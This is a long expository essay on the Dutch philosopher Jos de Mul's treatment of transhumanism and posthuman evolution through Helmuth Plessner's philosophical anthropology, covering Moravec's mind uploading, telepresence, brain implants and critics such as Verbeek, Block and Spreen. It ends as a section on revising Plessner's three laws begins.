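# Jos de Mul on transhumanism, posthuman evolution and Homo sapiens 3.0

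## Who Jos de Mul is and what he takes from Helmuth Plessner

Jos de Mul (born 1956) is a Dutch philosopher who has written since about 2001 on transhumanism, the movement to use science and technology to take humans past their biological limits. He takes the transhumanist programme seriously because he thinks it continues what human culture, and perhaps evolution itself, has always done. But he rejects its picture of a mind without a body, and he doubts that anyone can keep human enhancement under control or that it will make people happier.

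Jos de Mul works in philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy that studies what kind of being a human is. He held the chair in that subject at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 1994 until he retired in 2022, and he also works on art and culture, information technology and biology. He studied in Utrecht and Amsterdam and took his doctorate at Nijmegen in 1993, according to Next Nature's profile *Jos de Mul*. From 2005 to 2011 he was vice-president of the Helmuth Plessner Gesellschaft, a society named after the German philosopher and trained biologist (1892–1985). Most of the concepts De Mul uses to discuss transhumanism and posthuman evolution come from Plessner.

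De Mul's first work on the subject, the essay *Transhumanism*, appeared on the website Rhizome and in print in 2001. It became a chapter of *Cyberspace Odyssee* (2002), a book on how computers and networks affect art, religion, science and the human form of life. The Dutch edition won the Socrates Prize for the best philosophy book in Dutch in 2003, according to the abstract of the English edition, *Cyberspace Odyssey* (2010). The English edition was translated from the sixth Dutch edition. Another chapter, "Helmuth Plessner for Cyborgs", also appeared as a journal article in 2003. In it, De Mul uses Plessner to argue against the idea of a bodiless life in cyberspace.

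Two books followed in 2014. *Kunstmatig van nature* ("Artificial by Nature") looks ahead to what may come after Homo sapiens. It was the Essay of the Month of Philosophy in the Netherlands and reached its third printing in 2024, according to the page *Jos de Mul* from his publisher, Boom. He opened the 2014 Day of Philosophy in Tilburg with a lecture also called *Kunstmatig van nature* (2014). The other book, De Mul's *Plessner's Philosophical Anthropology* (2014), has 26 chapters and grew out of a 2009 conference in Rotterdam. He edited it and wrote the introduction and the closing chapter.

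In 2023 he published an essay on "tragic humanism", his name for the view that humans are responsible for a technology they can neither give up nor fully control. The theme of his 2024 book *Welkom in het Symbioceen* ("Welcome to the Symbiocene"), according to Erasmus Magazine's *Carefully Reckless with Jos De Mul*, is that nature, culture and technology are so intertwined that humans deceive themselves when they think they stand apart from the earth and can manage it. His most recent book, *Macht en menselijke natuur* (2026), with Jan Vorstenbosch and Julien Kloeg, has the same title, in Dutch, as Plessner's 1931 book on politics.

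### Plessner's stages of life

Plessner studied medicine, zoology and philosophy, and published his main work, *Die Stufen des Organischen und der Mensch* ("The Levels of the Organic and Man"), in 1928. It had little success. Its German was difficult, and Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* had appeared the year before. In 1933 Plessner lost his post in Cologne because of his Jewish ancestry. He found a new one in Groningen, went into hiding there in 1943, and taught there again after the war until 1951. He therefore had Dutch pupils long before a complete English translation of the *Stufen* appeared in 2019.

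The book starts from the difference between living and lifeless things. Some biologists of Plessner's day attributed that difference to a special life force, while others held that it was only chemistry. Plessner rejected both views. He didn't dispute the chemistry, and in 1964 he quoted with approval the prediction that chemists would one day synthesise a structure able to pass on genes. But he held that chemistry explains how a living thing does what it does and leaves open what being alive is. His own answer is based on how a thing relates to its boundary.

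In De Mul's terms, a stone has a contour, where the stone stops and the air begins, but no boundary. A living body has a boundary because things cross it, and the organism keeps itself going by taking things in and giving things off. This boundary belongs to the organism in a way that the contour does not belong to the stone. Loht writes in the review *Helmuth Plessner* that a stone occupies its place, while a living thing claims one. Plessner calls the way a living thing relates to its own boundary with the world *positionality*, and the stages of life are different forms of it.

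A plant has a boundary but no centre. Plessner calls its form open because the plant merges directly into its surroundings and has to live on what they offer where it stands. It absorbs water that reaches its roots, but it has no centre from which it could feel thirst or search for water.

Animals have a closed form, in which a centre stands between the body and its surroundings. This centre is physically the nervous system and psychically an awareness of the environment. With a closed form, an animal no longer has food lying against its skin and must go and find it, but it can also act. In De Mul's summary, an animal has a body and is also *in* its body, and it lives from that centre without any distance from it.

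Humans also live from a centre, but they relate to that centre as well. This is *eccentric positionality*, where "eccentric" means off-centre. A woman giving a speech, for example, sees the faces in the front row, feels that her mouth is dry and reaches for the next sentence. She does all this from her centre, as any animal would. But she also imagines how her voice sounds from the back row, notices that her left hand won't keep still, and wonders whether she looks as nervous as she feels. She experiences the speech, and she experiences herself experiencing it. She cannot leave her centre to view herself from outside, because the hand she is watching is still her own.

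Plessner therefore describes the human in three ways at once. The speaker is a body, she is in her body, and she is outside it as the point of view from which she is both. So she lives in three worlds, each with two sides. In the outer world, her body is both a thing that can trip over a cable and the living body with which she speaks. In her inner world, nervousness drives her, and she also observes it. In the shared world of culture, she says "I" in a language and by rules of public speaking that she received from a "we".

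In the closing chapter of the 2014 volume, De Mul calls the outside position virtual, a relation that the living body has to itself rather than a second place. Much of his later disagreement with transhumanists depends on this. If a separate mind gave us the power to stand back from ourselves, we might hope to extract and preserve it. But if standing back is something a body does in relation to itself, removing the body removes one of the relation's two terms.

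Plessner relied on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees to distinguish humans from animals. As Loht reports, he concluded from them that even the cleverest animal "lacks a sense of the negative", meaning that it cannot grasp what is there but not perceived, such as the back of a thing. That evidence is old, and newer findings challenge the distinction. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argues that circuits for laughter lie in ancient parts of the brain that humans share with chimpanzees and rats. Heleen Pott, a contributor to De Mul's volume, replies that rats may well laugh but that only humans burst out laughing, in the sense of losing command of their bodies and experiencing the loss. This reply is consistent with Plessner, but it can hardly count as independent support because it relies on the one kind of laughter that already presupposes eccentricity.

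Plessner defines the human stage by a structure, not by membership of a species, so beings other than humans could in principle reach it. In the same volume, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt likewise argues that an artificial life form with eccentric positionality would in principle qualify as a person. Plessner's stages describe what has to be the case for something to live as a plant, an animal or a human, and he leaves aside how one form evolved from another. De Mul thinks this omission is a mistake. Following Lolle Nauta, who was Plessner's pupil in Groningen and later his successor there, he wants to add the dimension of time and ask how technology affects the human form of life.

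### The three laws

Plessner derives three "anthropological laws" from eccentric positionality. Each describes something that he thinks comes with being at a distance from oneself. Unlike laws of physics, they don't involve quantities or predictions.

The law of *natural artificiality* is that humans need tools and culture because of the kind of being they are. Unlike an animal at one with its centre, which simply lives, a human also stands outside that centre, and so has no settled place and has to make a life for itself. Harrington, in a review of Plessner's *Political Anthropology* and *Levels of Organic Life and the Human*, writes that such a being must make itself into "something" and can do so only provisionally. For that it needs things with enough weight of their own to hold on to, such as houses, customs and scripts. A human with plenty of food and no enemies would still need an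 artificial world, because Plessner does not mean a felt need or, primarily, a need to survive.

De Mul concludes that humans have always been cyborgs, beings composed of organic and technological parts. He grants that a knife or a book is not part of anyone's biological body, but in use it becomes part of how a person moves and thinks. Writing makes up for the limits of a human lifespan, since it lets people pass on what they knew after they die. The telescope and the microscope make up for the spatial limits of the senses.

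This is why De Mul used "artificial by nature" as the title of both the Dutch book and the introduction to the Plessner volume. The idea lets him set aside the most common objection to enhancement, that it is unnatural. If humans, culture and technology have developed together from the beginning, then an implant is no more foreign to human nature than a written page. Humans have always used artificial means, but that does not show that any particular one is good for them, and De Mul does not claim that it does. He writes that since people will keep modifying themselves anyway, the question is to what end and how.

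*Mediated immediacy* applies both to experience and to the things people make. The speaker's contact with her audience feels direct, but it runs through her body and her language and would be impossible without them. Animals also reach the world through their bodies, but humans are aware of doing so. An invention, in turn, has what Plessner calls an "inner weight", a character that its inventor has to discover and cannot simply decide. It depends on people to make it, but once it exists it is also independent of them.

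De Mul uses the law mainly as an argument about control, whereas Loht presents it mainly as a doctrine of expression, of how humans give form to their contact with the world. De Mul argues that technical acts have unintended side effects and that other people's plans cross ours, so there are strict limits to what anyone can predict or steer. He is right about these limits, but they don't follow from the law alone. A stone bridge has plenty of inner weight and is entirely predictable. The law does establish that making a thing is different from controlling it. How much control a maker has must be settled case by case, and there is much more reason for alarm about a technology that acts and changes by itself than about a bridge.

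According to the law of the *utopian standpoint*, humans cannot stop longing for the safety, native soil and peace with their fate that their form of life denies them. Religion promises these things, but De Mul notes that in a society like the Dutch one, many people now expect them from technology. He thinks this hope is no better founded than the religious one. Attempts to build a paradise often end in its opposite. He recalls Plessner's view that inhumanity is not confined to any particular period, because a being that can stand outside itself can also negate itself.

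Transhumanists can reply that the law holds for eccentric beings, and that they propose to change what kind of beings we are. Plessner would not have been persuaded, because he thought no higher form of positionality was possible. De Mul thinks Plessner was wrong about this, so he cannot dismiss the reply as quickly.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

De Mul writes in two debates that use many of the same terms but have little else in common. One is about transhumanism, which is a programme. Under Max More's 1990 definition, quoted on the website *What is Transhumanism?*, transhumanists seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. The posthuman, in this usage, is a being that does not exist yet and that would descend from humans, or be made by them, but would no longer be human.

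Academic or "critical" posthumanism criticizes the humanist picture of "man" as rational, master of himself and set above the rest of nature. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, counts Rosi Braidotti, Donna Haraway and Katherine Hayles among its founders, and observes that they value the figure of the posthuman, Hayles to a lesser extent, for its subversive political force. Someone can fully accept this criticism without wanting implants, and many transhumanists hold on to the ideals of reason and self-mastery that the critics attack.

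De Mul came to transhumanism through a dispute about that criticism. Harry Kunneman, then rector of the University for Humanist Studies in Utrecht, had urged humanists to learn from a "good" postmodernism, the philosophical critique of the autonomous subject. He contrasted it with a "bad" postmodernism, the fast, image-driven and networked culture of late capitalism. In *Transhumanism* De Mul objects that Kunneman dismisses the bad kind without argument, although Kunneman faults other humanists for treating the good kind that way. The bad kind is also spreading across the world, and its champions cite a humanist ideal, unrestricted self-realisation, as their reason for wanting to rise above the human. De Mul does not side with the transhumanists, but he chose to discuss them because they state this programme most openly.

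The critics of "man" also objected to philosophical anthropology, De Mul's own discipline. Michel Foucault wrote that man would be erased like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and many readers expected philosophical anthropology to disappear too, since it seemed to assume a fixed human nature and to put humans at the centre of everything. De Mul grants that Plessner treated eccentric positionality as a kind of unchanging essence, even though it is what makes human history open. But he defends Plessner against the charge of human-centredness. As centred beings we cannot help starting from ourselves, but because we are also eccentric, we can take up the standpoint of another species and criticise our own. This explains how there can be deep ecologists such as Arne Naess. The factory farms that deep ecologists complain of exist despite this ability, and De Mul concedes that people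 seldom use it to the full.

De Mul sees the two debates meet in the converging technologies of biotechnology, nanotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Darwin unsettled the human place in nature mainly in theory, and Foucault's end of man was an idea in books, but genetic modification and electronic implants could bring about such an end in living bodies.

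## The transhumanist programme and De Mul's answer to it

When De Mul first wrote about transhumanists, their associations had only a few thousand members worldwide, most of them from the natural sciences and information technology. But they agreed on a programme, which De Mul (2001) quotes in *Transhumanismo*, the Spanish version of his essay. He takes it from the press release in which Dutch transhumanists announced their association, Transcedo, in 1997.

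### Humanism with something added

Transcedo described transhumanism as a kind of humanism with something added. De Mul compares it with the Dutch humanist J.P. van Praag's principles and finds that they largely agree. Like van Praag, transhumanists think that humans belong to nature, depend on one another and are equal. They also think that people are free to choose, that reason makes them responsible for themselves and others, and that no god planned the world. But De Mul finds transhumanists more reductionist and more hostile to religion than continental humanists.

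Transhumanists refuse to accept a lifespan of about eighty years as "natural", let alone "good". Transcedo expected genetic engineering to bring cures for hereditary diseases, and later more intelligent and better-looking people, while others feared it would produce monsters. Transhumanists who were afraid of dying too early put their hopes in cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain after death. De Mul counted about seventy people frozen by American companies and about a thousand applicants worldwide.

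The refusal is harder to dismiss than it may sound. In some parts of the world the average lifespan has almost quadrupled, from twenty years to eighty, and hardly anyone regrets it. Anyone who thinks eighty is the right length has to explain why it happens to be the length we have just reached. One answer is that the maximum has stayed at about 120 years throughout, so the earlier gain allowed more people to grow old, while transhumanists want to end ageing. We can be glad that children no longer die of measles and still wonder what would become of a society in which older people no longer died and made room for them.

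On *What is Transhumanism?*, transhumanists make much the same case. Humanists already use reason to improve people, mainly through education and culture, and transhumanists see no grounds for stopping there. They also think the programme can be worthwhile without fulfilling its most spectacular promises. People may live longer in good health even if nobody becomes immortal, and surgeons may learn to store organs for transplants even if nobody can revive a frozen body. This modest version is the most persuasive part of the programme, because we can judge each step by its results.

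They are less careful about the worry that an endless life would be boring, and answer, "Why not try it and see?" This is a fair reply about a longer life, since a person can stop prolonging it. But they also hope to change people's desires and moods, and there the reply is poor, because the person judging the result will no longer have the desires that prompted the doubt.

### Moravec's *Mind Children*

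Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went much further in *Mind Children* (1988). De Mul concentrates on Moravec because his version of the programme is one of the most radical. Moravec starts from the weakness of the body. Accidents, poisons, radiation and bad food damage it easily, and even at its best it is slow and tires quickly. People have always made up for this with tools, and for their poor memories with writing and computers. Artificial organs and genetic engineering would help too, but Moravec thinks they cannot overcome the limits of biological material, so he proposes moving the mind out of it.

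A robot surgeon with billions of microscopic electrical and chemical sensors scans the brain layer by layer. From the scan it builds a computer simulation of all the physical and chemical processes in the tissue, which is then loaded into a robot's mechanical brain. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes such an operation from the patient's point of view. The patient stays awake and holds a button that switches between a small clump of brain tissue and its simulation. She switches back and forth, and once she is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until no brain is left.

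The button cannot test whether the simulation preserves the patient's experience, because an accurate simulation would make her say that she noticed no difference even if something in that experience had gone missing.

Moravec believes that she survives because he accepts the idea of pattern identity. He thinks that a mind arises from matter once the matter is complex enough, so he doesn't need to posit a soul. He argues that the body replaces all its atoms during a life, yet its structure stays the same, and so does the person. He concludes that a person's identity lies in this structure and the processes that go on in it, which a computer could also have.

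If Moravec is right about the atoms, no particular atom matters to who someone is. But this doesn't show that the pattern is enough, because the living body that exchanged the atoms has also lasted. Plessner considered this exchange across a boundary the mark of a living thing, so Moravec's observation fits Plessner's picture of a person at least as well as Moravec's own.

Copies make the problem clearer. Moravec expects people to keep back-ups of their minds so that they can survive the destruction of an artificial body. Suppose a woman makes a back-up on Monday and a lorry crushes her robot body on Thursday. The person who wakes up from the back-up remembers Monday and believes she is the same woman. But technicians could have started the copy on Tuesday, while the woman was still alive, and then there would have been two people. Moravec more or less accepts this, comparing extra copies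 to clones, which soon have their own experiences and gradually become different people.

He could still maintain that having such a successor is as good as surviving. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who likewise writes that uploading would create "a new and equally valid version of that person". This view is defensible, but it promises less than immortality, and the woman would still have every reason to avoid being hit by the lorry.

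Moravec sees the transfer as only a beginning. A robot body can have eyes with zoom lenses that also see infrared light, and a simulated brain can run faster and take in whole reference works. Since minds that never die would soon overcrowd the earth, people would travel as data to settle on other planets, for which artificial bodies are better suited anyway. Minds could merge, wholly or in part, and add the skills and experiences of other species to their own. In the end a single civilisation would spread outwards from the sun and turn lifeless matter into mind. If it met another such civilisation, the two would need only a way to translate each other's memories to negotiate a merger, and the whole universe might become one thinking thing.

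De Mul says Moravec's work sometimes reads like an orgy of fantasies about control. He also sees an old religious hope in it, because Moravec's posthumans would have the immortality that believers hope for and the omnipresence, omnipotence and omniscience they attribute to God.

### Why humanists have to answer

Many humanists would stop reading at this point, and Kunneman's criticism of "bad" postmodernism had given them a reason to. He thought it was more nihilistic than anything in postmodern philosophy, and more dangerous to reason and autonomy. He admired Montaigne's sixteenth-century humanism, with its attention to the body and to circumstances, and contrasted it with the humanism of the last two centuries, which had become allied with technology and control.

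De Mul has some sympathy for this return to Montaigne, but he finds Kunneman inconsistent. Kunneman agrees with the postmodernists that we should stop thinking in ranked opposites, such as high and low or man and woman, yet he divides both humanism and postmodernism into a good kind and a bad kind. Defenders of the bad kind say that the alliance of humanity and technology, which Kunneman loathes, has done much for fairness and equality. They also appeal to unrestricted self-realisation, so a humanist who wants to keep self-realisation as an ideal without leaving the human behind has to say where it should stop, and why.

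Humanists could also deny that transhumanism is a form of humanism. CASTAC's *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere* (2017), a post on a blog about the anthropology of technology, does so because transhumanists are very anxious about extinction and care a good deal about non-human flourishing. Anxiety seems a weak reason, since humanists can be anxious too. The concern for non-human flourishing is a stronger one. If the being at the end of the process is no longer human, and perhaps not even the same person, it is unclear whose self has been realised. A transhumanist will reply that education also turns people into someone their younger selves would hardly recognise. The dispute is then about how much a self can change and still be the self that is developing, which Kunneman's label does not settle.

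The question did come up in Kunneman's own circle. In the subtitle of *Human Rights and Transhumanism*, published in a volume on genomics and democracy that Kunneman co-edited, Suárez Müller (2013) asks whether a humanist transhumanism is possible.

### A tendency, and whether to approve of it

De Mul also thinks that the programme is less fantastic than it looks. When he wrote, doctors were already implanting pacemakers, heart valves, insulin pumps and electronic senses, and researchers could clone animals and rearrange single atoms. He cites the biologist Gregory Paul and the artificial intelligence expert Earl Cox, who predicted in 1996 that a substantial part of the programme could be real by the middle of the twenty-first century. These technologies support some parts of the programme much better than others, since a pacemaker that keeps a body working is no evidence that anyone can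 live without a body.

De Mul recalls that researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics badly overestimated their progress in the 1950s and 1960s, and he accepts that pattern identity may be false. But he writes that we should take transhumanists seriously even if they are wrong about pattern identity and their forecasts fail, because their programme reflects a tendency in the development of human culture that seems to have its basis in the evolution of life itself.

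Moravec (1989) had made a similar connection in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*. Evolution, he writes, worked by blind chance for at least three billion years and produced nervous systems that can learn. He calls learning a faster kind of evolution, which stores information in the connections between cells instead of in DNA. If this is right, a mind that redesigns itself is the next step in the long acceleration of evolution.

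In *Cyberspace Odyssey* De Mul describes human history as a journey. Since the first hominins appeared in East Africa, five to seven million years ago, humans have kept going beyond their horizon. They spread over the earth and then left it, built microscopes and telescopes, and used language to reach beyond the present into the past and the future. He calls technology an "ontological machine", meaning that it keeps changing what the human world is and what humans are. The book's chapter on transhumanism includes a section entitled "Evolutionary Chance, Acceleration, and Technology". G.P. (2002) forwarded De Mul's own outline of the argument to a mailing list in *3 new articles on Transhumanity*. In that outline, De Mul concludes only that the transhumanists' scenario is "not without plausibility".

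The tendency he describes is real, but nearly all his examples are extensions. A telescope lets an astronomer see further without replacing her eye, whereas uploading would discard the eye. One can therefore accept the whole history of human tools and still doubt that it leads towards Moravec's robots. Appealing to evolution is also awkward, since Moravec himself says that it makes progress "by burying its many mistakes".

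A tendency would not be a reason to approve, either. People have long tended to make war, with better weapons each time, and nobody recommends war for that reason. De Mul sees the fate of humanity in his hero Odysseus, who pretended to be mad to avoid going to Troy and afterwards wanted only to go home, while the winds kept blowing him somewhere else. But being blown a long way did not give Odysseus a reason to go, and De Mul writes in his foreword that although a "cyber future" seems inevitable, what it will look like depends on our choices.

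Approving of enhancement does not require a favourable trend either. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that we can have a moral duty to pursue enhancement even if historical progress is an illusion and the future looks bleak. So the tendency does not settle the moral question. It does give us a reason to prepare, and some reason to doubt that a general ban would hold. That is enough for De Mul's purpose, because he is arguing against people who would rather not discuss the matter. He calls the last section of his chapter "Uncomfortable Questions for Humanists".

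### Minds without bodies

De Mul's own sharpest objection to Moravec came in the 2003 article on Plessner and cyborgs. Moravec thinks that people could exist in cyberspace without a body. De Mul replies that experience in cyberspace is entirely bodily, even when a person sees and acts through a distant robot. Someone who puts on a headset and enters a virtual room still sees it from a particular position. She bends down to look under the virtual table, and afterwards her neck hurts. She has stopped paying attention for a while to the room she is standing in, but she has not left her body.

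De Mul thinks that people misdescribe this experience because they start from Descartes, who held that mind and body are two separate substances. In *Virtual Anthropology*, a short summary of the version in *Cyberspace Odyssey*, he also names Plato as a source, because he sees in cyberspace a revival of the old dream of escaping the body as if it were a prison.

Moravec would not much mind the comparison. He is a materialist, but he thinks a mind can move from one body to another without loss, and he used the word "dualism" in a title himself. De Mul had partly conceded the point in a note to the 2001 essay, where he wrote that Descartes's dualism was less a doctrine about what exists than a scientific programme, and that a mind living inside a machine would provisionally carry it out. The 2003 article shows that nobody has carried out that programme yet, but it cannot establish what engineers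 will never be able to build, because it describes what people experience in virtual worlds now, while they still have bodies.

The obvious reply for a defender of uploading is to supply a body, as Moravec does. At the end of his *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the patient gets a new body "in the style, color and material of your choice". In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the brain, still in a vat at that stage, connects at will to "rented" robot bodies in distant places or to simulated bodies.

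There is evidence that an upload would need something of the kind. The Conversation's *Silicon soul* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Donald Hebb paid students to lie down day and night in glasses, helmets and gloves that cut off most of their senses. Most gave up after two or three days because they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate. The experiment suggests that a mind needs some sensory input, but it does not support the claim that the senses must be biological. *Silicon soul* concludes only that an uploaded brain would need an artificial body that can perceive.

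However, Moravec did not always want to restore the body. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) argues that the senses evolved for a wild world and are becoming a liability. He asks why someone with artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex should read a screen at all, when the text could go straight into her mind. De Mul's objection applies fully to this proposal but has much less force against an upload with a good robot body.

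To object to that as well, De Mul would have to show that only a living body will do. *I0I00I0II ... Ich, digital?* (2020), an article in a theological journal from Graz, comes close to this by arguing that uploading relies on a disputed theory of the mind and ignores how much our mental life depends on our bodily constitution. Plessner's theory doesn't fully support the claim, since it defines the human form by a structure that an artificial being could in principle have. A robot that sustained itself by exchange with its surroundings might have a boundary in Plessner's sense. A simulated body is a harder case. The program can represent a body that takes in food, but the computer takes in only electricity, and it is doubtful whether a represented boundary is a boundary of anything.

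The Dutch-language magazine Eos Wetenschap returned to the subject in De Mul and Swimmen's *Mind uploading. De geest uit het vlees* ("the mind out of the flesh", 2020), an interview with De Mul, Graziano and Francis Heylighen, whose Brussels research group De Mul had linked to transhumanism in 2001. Graziano had written the year before that no law of physics forbids uploading, though working out the details may take centuries. Transhumanism would survive even if he were wrong, because it is not tied to any specific technology, as Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* explains. People who give up on uploading can still want implants, altered genes and a much longer life, and De Mul's defence of the body gives them no reason not to.

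## Whether technology can carry humans beyond the human form of life

Plessner thought that no stage of life could be higher than the human one. He wrote that once a living thing can stand outside its own centre and has come "behind itself", no further rise is possible. For example, a woman who notices that she is nervous can also notice that she is noticing it, and so on indefinitely. But she is only repeating the same step, which doesn't turn her into a different kind of being.

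In *Philosophical Anthropology 2.0* (2014), the closing chapter of his Plessner volume, De Mul objects that eccentricity has a history. Life has evolved through a series of accidents over about four billion years, and humans came to stand back from themselves partly through their own inventions, starting with mirrors and writing. He therefore finds it naive, especially for a biologist, to declare the present stage the last. Only experience of future forms of life, organic or artificial, can show whether it is.

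De Mul is right that Plessner could not rule out further stages in advance. In the foreword to the second edition of the *Stufen*, Plessner explains that his theory starts from a given fact and works back to the conditions that make it possible. A method that starts from the forms of life we know can hardly exclude forms we have yet to meet. A defender of Plessner could object that history is irrelevant because the number of stages is fixed, as geometry fixes the number of regular solids at five, but Plessner did not claim to derive his stages that way. De Mul still needs an example to show that the series actually continues, and he thinks that telepresence is one.

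### The doubled centre

Telepresence is perceiving and acting at a distance through a robot's sensors and limbs. Suppose a woman sits in a van and uses a robot to search a flooded cellar across the street. The robot's camera turns when she turns her head. She sees the cellar wall from where the robot stands, hears water dripping to its left, and reaches for a valve with its arm. Meanwhile, she still feels the van seat under her and numbness in one of her own feet.

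In De Mul's description of such a case, her sight and hearing now have their centre in the robot, while bodily feeling keeps its centre in her organic body, so the centre of her experience has doubled. She also stands outside both bodies, since she can relate to herself as the one in the van and as the one in the cellar. De Mul calls this *poly-eccentric positionality*. In *Plessner and Technology*, a chapter of the same volume, the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek stresses that the centre is in both places and has not moved to the robot. He describes people who act in a virtual world through an avatar in the same way.

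De Mul counts this as a new kind of positionality because the human standpoint outside the centre has until now been only virtual. He argues that telepresence gives this standpoint a body and so makes the eccentricity real. If the robot climbed out of the cellar, crossed the street and pointed its camera through the window of the van, the woman would see herself from a place where she really has eyes. De Mul adds that this may cause dissociation, at least from a human point of view.

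The experience is odd, but De Mul's own description of it counts against the conclusion. If the woman stands outside both bodies, the robot has given her a second place to look from rather than become her outside standpoint, and she relates to that place just as she relates to the first. Her eccentric position is still virtual, and only her centre has multiplied. A monkey that learned to see and grasp through a robot would also have two centres in De Mul's sense, without ever standing back from either.

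Block (2019), in *Machina sapiens*, argues that by Plessner's own logic, De Mul fails to justify a new stage. The robot example gives Block's argument a good deal of support. Plessner's stages depend on a living boundary, and the robot's casing is only a contour. If the water ruins the robot, the woman loses a view of the cellar and is back in the van with her numb foot, still with one body to keep alive.

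Block also defends a stronger claim, that Plessner's framework leaves no room for any posthuman stage. She bases it on what Plessner calls double aspectivity: a living thing always has an inner and an outer aspect, as when we feel a hand from within and also see it as a thing among other things. This claim is less of a problem for De Mul than her first objection, because he wants to revise the framework. A form of life that doesn't fit Plessner's levels may still exist, and we would then need other levels. But De Mul also says that poly-eccentricity fits into the "contingent logic" of Plessner's stages, which conflicts with revising them. If telepresence is the next stage by Plessner's measure, Block's first objection defeats it. Otherwise, De Mul needs a different measure, which he has yet to supply.

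De Mul returned to the question in a German chapter published in 2019, the same year as Block's article. *Playing at Being Human*, a joint project by two video artists and a philosopher (Boisseau, Westermeyer and Zerbib), adapts a diagram of plant, animal and human from that chapter. The chapter's title raises the question of whether polycentricity and poly-eccentricity are new stages of positionality, and names remote-controlled robots, craniopagus twins and global brains as the cases to consider. The title is more cautious than the 2014 argument would suggest. It also lists having several centres separately from having several eccentric positions, which is the distinction needed for the case of the monkey.

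Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, discusses the Hogan twins, who are joined at the head and whose brains connect at the thalamus, a relay deep inside the brain. He concludes that they most likely share some conscious experiences while remaining two distinct subjects, though he grants that practical tests cannot show this directly. The twins may therefore be two subjects with a single experience between them, the reverse of the telepresence case, in which the woman in the van is one subject who can perceive from two places. They challenge Plessner's account more than any robot does, because they cast doubt on the assumption that each centre's experiences belong to it alone. But the twins are plainly human, so an unusual arrangement of centres cannot be enough for a higher stage.

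### Brain implants and the human form

Verbeek thinks that De Mul's extension of Plessner works for robots and virtual worlds but overlooks psychoactive drugs, genetic intervention and deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send a weak current into parts of the brain. These technologies change how a person relates to herself rather than giving her a second place to look from.

De Mul takes his example from a Dutch medical journal. A man with severe Parkinson's disease received such an implant, and his symptoms improved markedly, but he lost his inhibitions. He started affairs, spent all his money, and didn't notice that his behaviour had changed until his doctors stopped the stimulation for medical reasons. Then the disease came back, and he was bedridden and dependent. Because there was no setting between these two states, he eventually had himself admitted to a psychiatric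 hospital, where he could keep the stimulation on and others could protect him from what he did under its influence.

Verbeek argues that this patient had to decide "about the freedom of his own freedom". An eccentric being looks over its own shoulder, and he had to choose *how* to do so. Verbeek calls this position *meta-eccentricity*, being eccentric with regard to one's own eccentricity.

The example is a good one, although it fits the theory less neatly than Verbeek suggests. While the stimulation was on, the man didn't see how he had changed. The implant seems to have taken away part of his distance from himself, which he recovered only when the stimulation stopped. He needed ordinary eccentricity to recognise that the technology had given him an unusual choice.

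Verbeek thinks the patient is still human, and he gives two arguments. The first is that a human does not stop being an animal by gaining an eccentric position, so we don't become less human by gaining a meta-eccentric one. De Mul could accept this, because in Plessner's scheme each stage preserves the one below it. Humans are a new stage although they are still animals, and something could likewise remain human and stand on a stage above us. Verbeek's second argument is stronger. People have always shaped how they relate to themselves through their ideas about who they are and through customs and institutions, for example by following a monastic rule or keeping a diary. If meta-eccentricity has accompanied eccentricity from the start, the implant only makes it more visible and does not create a new stage.

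The sociologist Dierk Spreen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Not Terminated*, also in the 2014 volume. He thinks it unhelpful to say, as De Mul and Verbeek do, that humans have always been cyborgs. For Spreen, a person becomes a cyborg when a regulating device crosses the skin, and may become an ordinary human again if a surgeon removes it, but the cyborg is human too. Plessner wrote that being human "is not tied to a certain shape", and a being that uses artificial means to open up the world around it has no reason to exclude its own body. Someone with an implanted sense for magnetic fields would still both be a body and have one.

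Spreen also takes up the worry that a machine inside the body may act in its owner's place. A chip about four millimetres square can read the firing of neurons, and software translates the signals into movements. If the software misreads them, the patient's prosthesis does something she never intended. Spreen replies that humans have never had full command of their bodies. We burst out laughing or weep, and Plessner thought such losses of control were important for becoming a self. This reply shows that a prosthesis outside its owner's control doesn't make her posthuman, but not that it is harmless. Laughter is a person's own response to a situation, whereas a software error is not, and a stranger may have caused it. Spreen himself expects criminals to break into networked implants and security services to be tempted to do the same.

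He names De Mul's 2003 article among the works that infer the end of man from the spread of technology into the body, and he accuses them of tacitly assuming that humans existed before technology. This is unfair to De Mul, who has always denied it. But the argument about shape succeeds, because new organs and senses leave the stage of life unchanged.

The passage from Plessner that Spreen relies on contains an exception that would have helped De Mul. Plessner adds that the human *is* tied to a centralised form of organisation, because eccentricity depends on it. A being without a single centre would therefore fall outside the human form, even if it looked familiar. The woman in the van still has a single centre, since one nervous system does all her seeing and feeling. Many minds joined into one, a scenario De Mul develops elsewhere, would be a much better candidate for a being outside the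 human form.

De Mul's chapter does not answer these objections. He borrows Verbeek's term "meta-eccentricity" without disputing the conclusion that we stay human, and he does not respond to Spreen's criticism. His case for an open future withstands all three critics' objections, but his claim that telepresence has already begun to take us past the human stage does not.

### The three laws revised

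Much of the rest of the chapter does not depend on that claim. De Mul rewrites Plessner's three anthropological laws for an age of converging technologies, and the new versions satisfy neither the enthusiasts nor the conservatives in the existing debate about human enhancement. Two American reports strongly influenced that debate, according to *Human Enhancement and the Anthropology of the "Entire Human Being"* (2018). The first, from 2002, was based on a workshop organised by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, and dealt with converging technologies "for improving human performance". A year later, President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics published the far more cautious *Beyond Therapy*.

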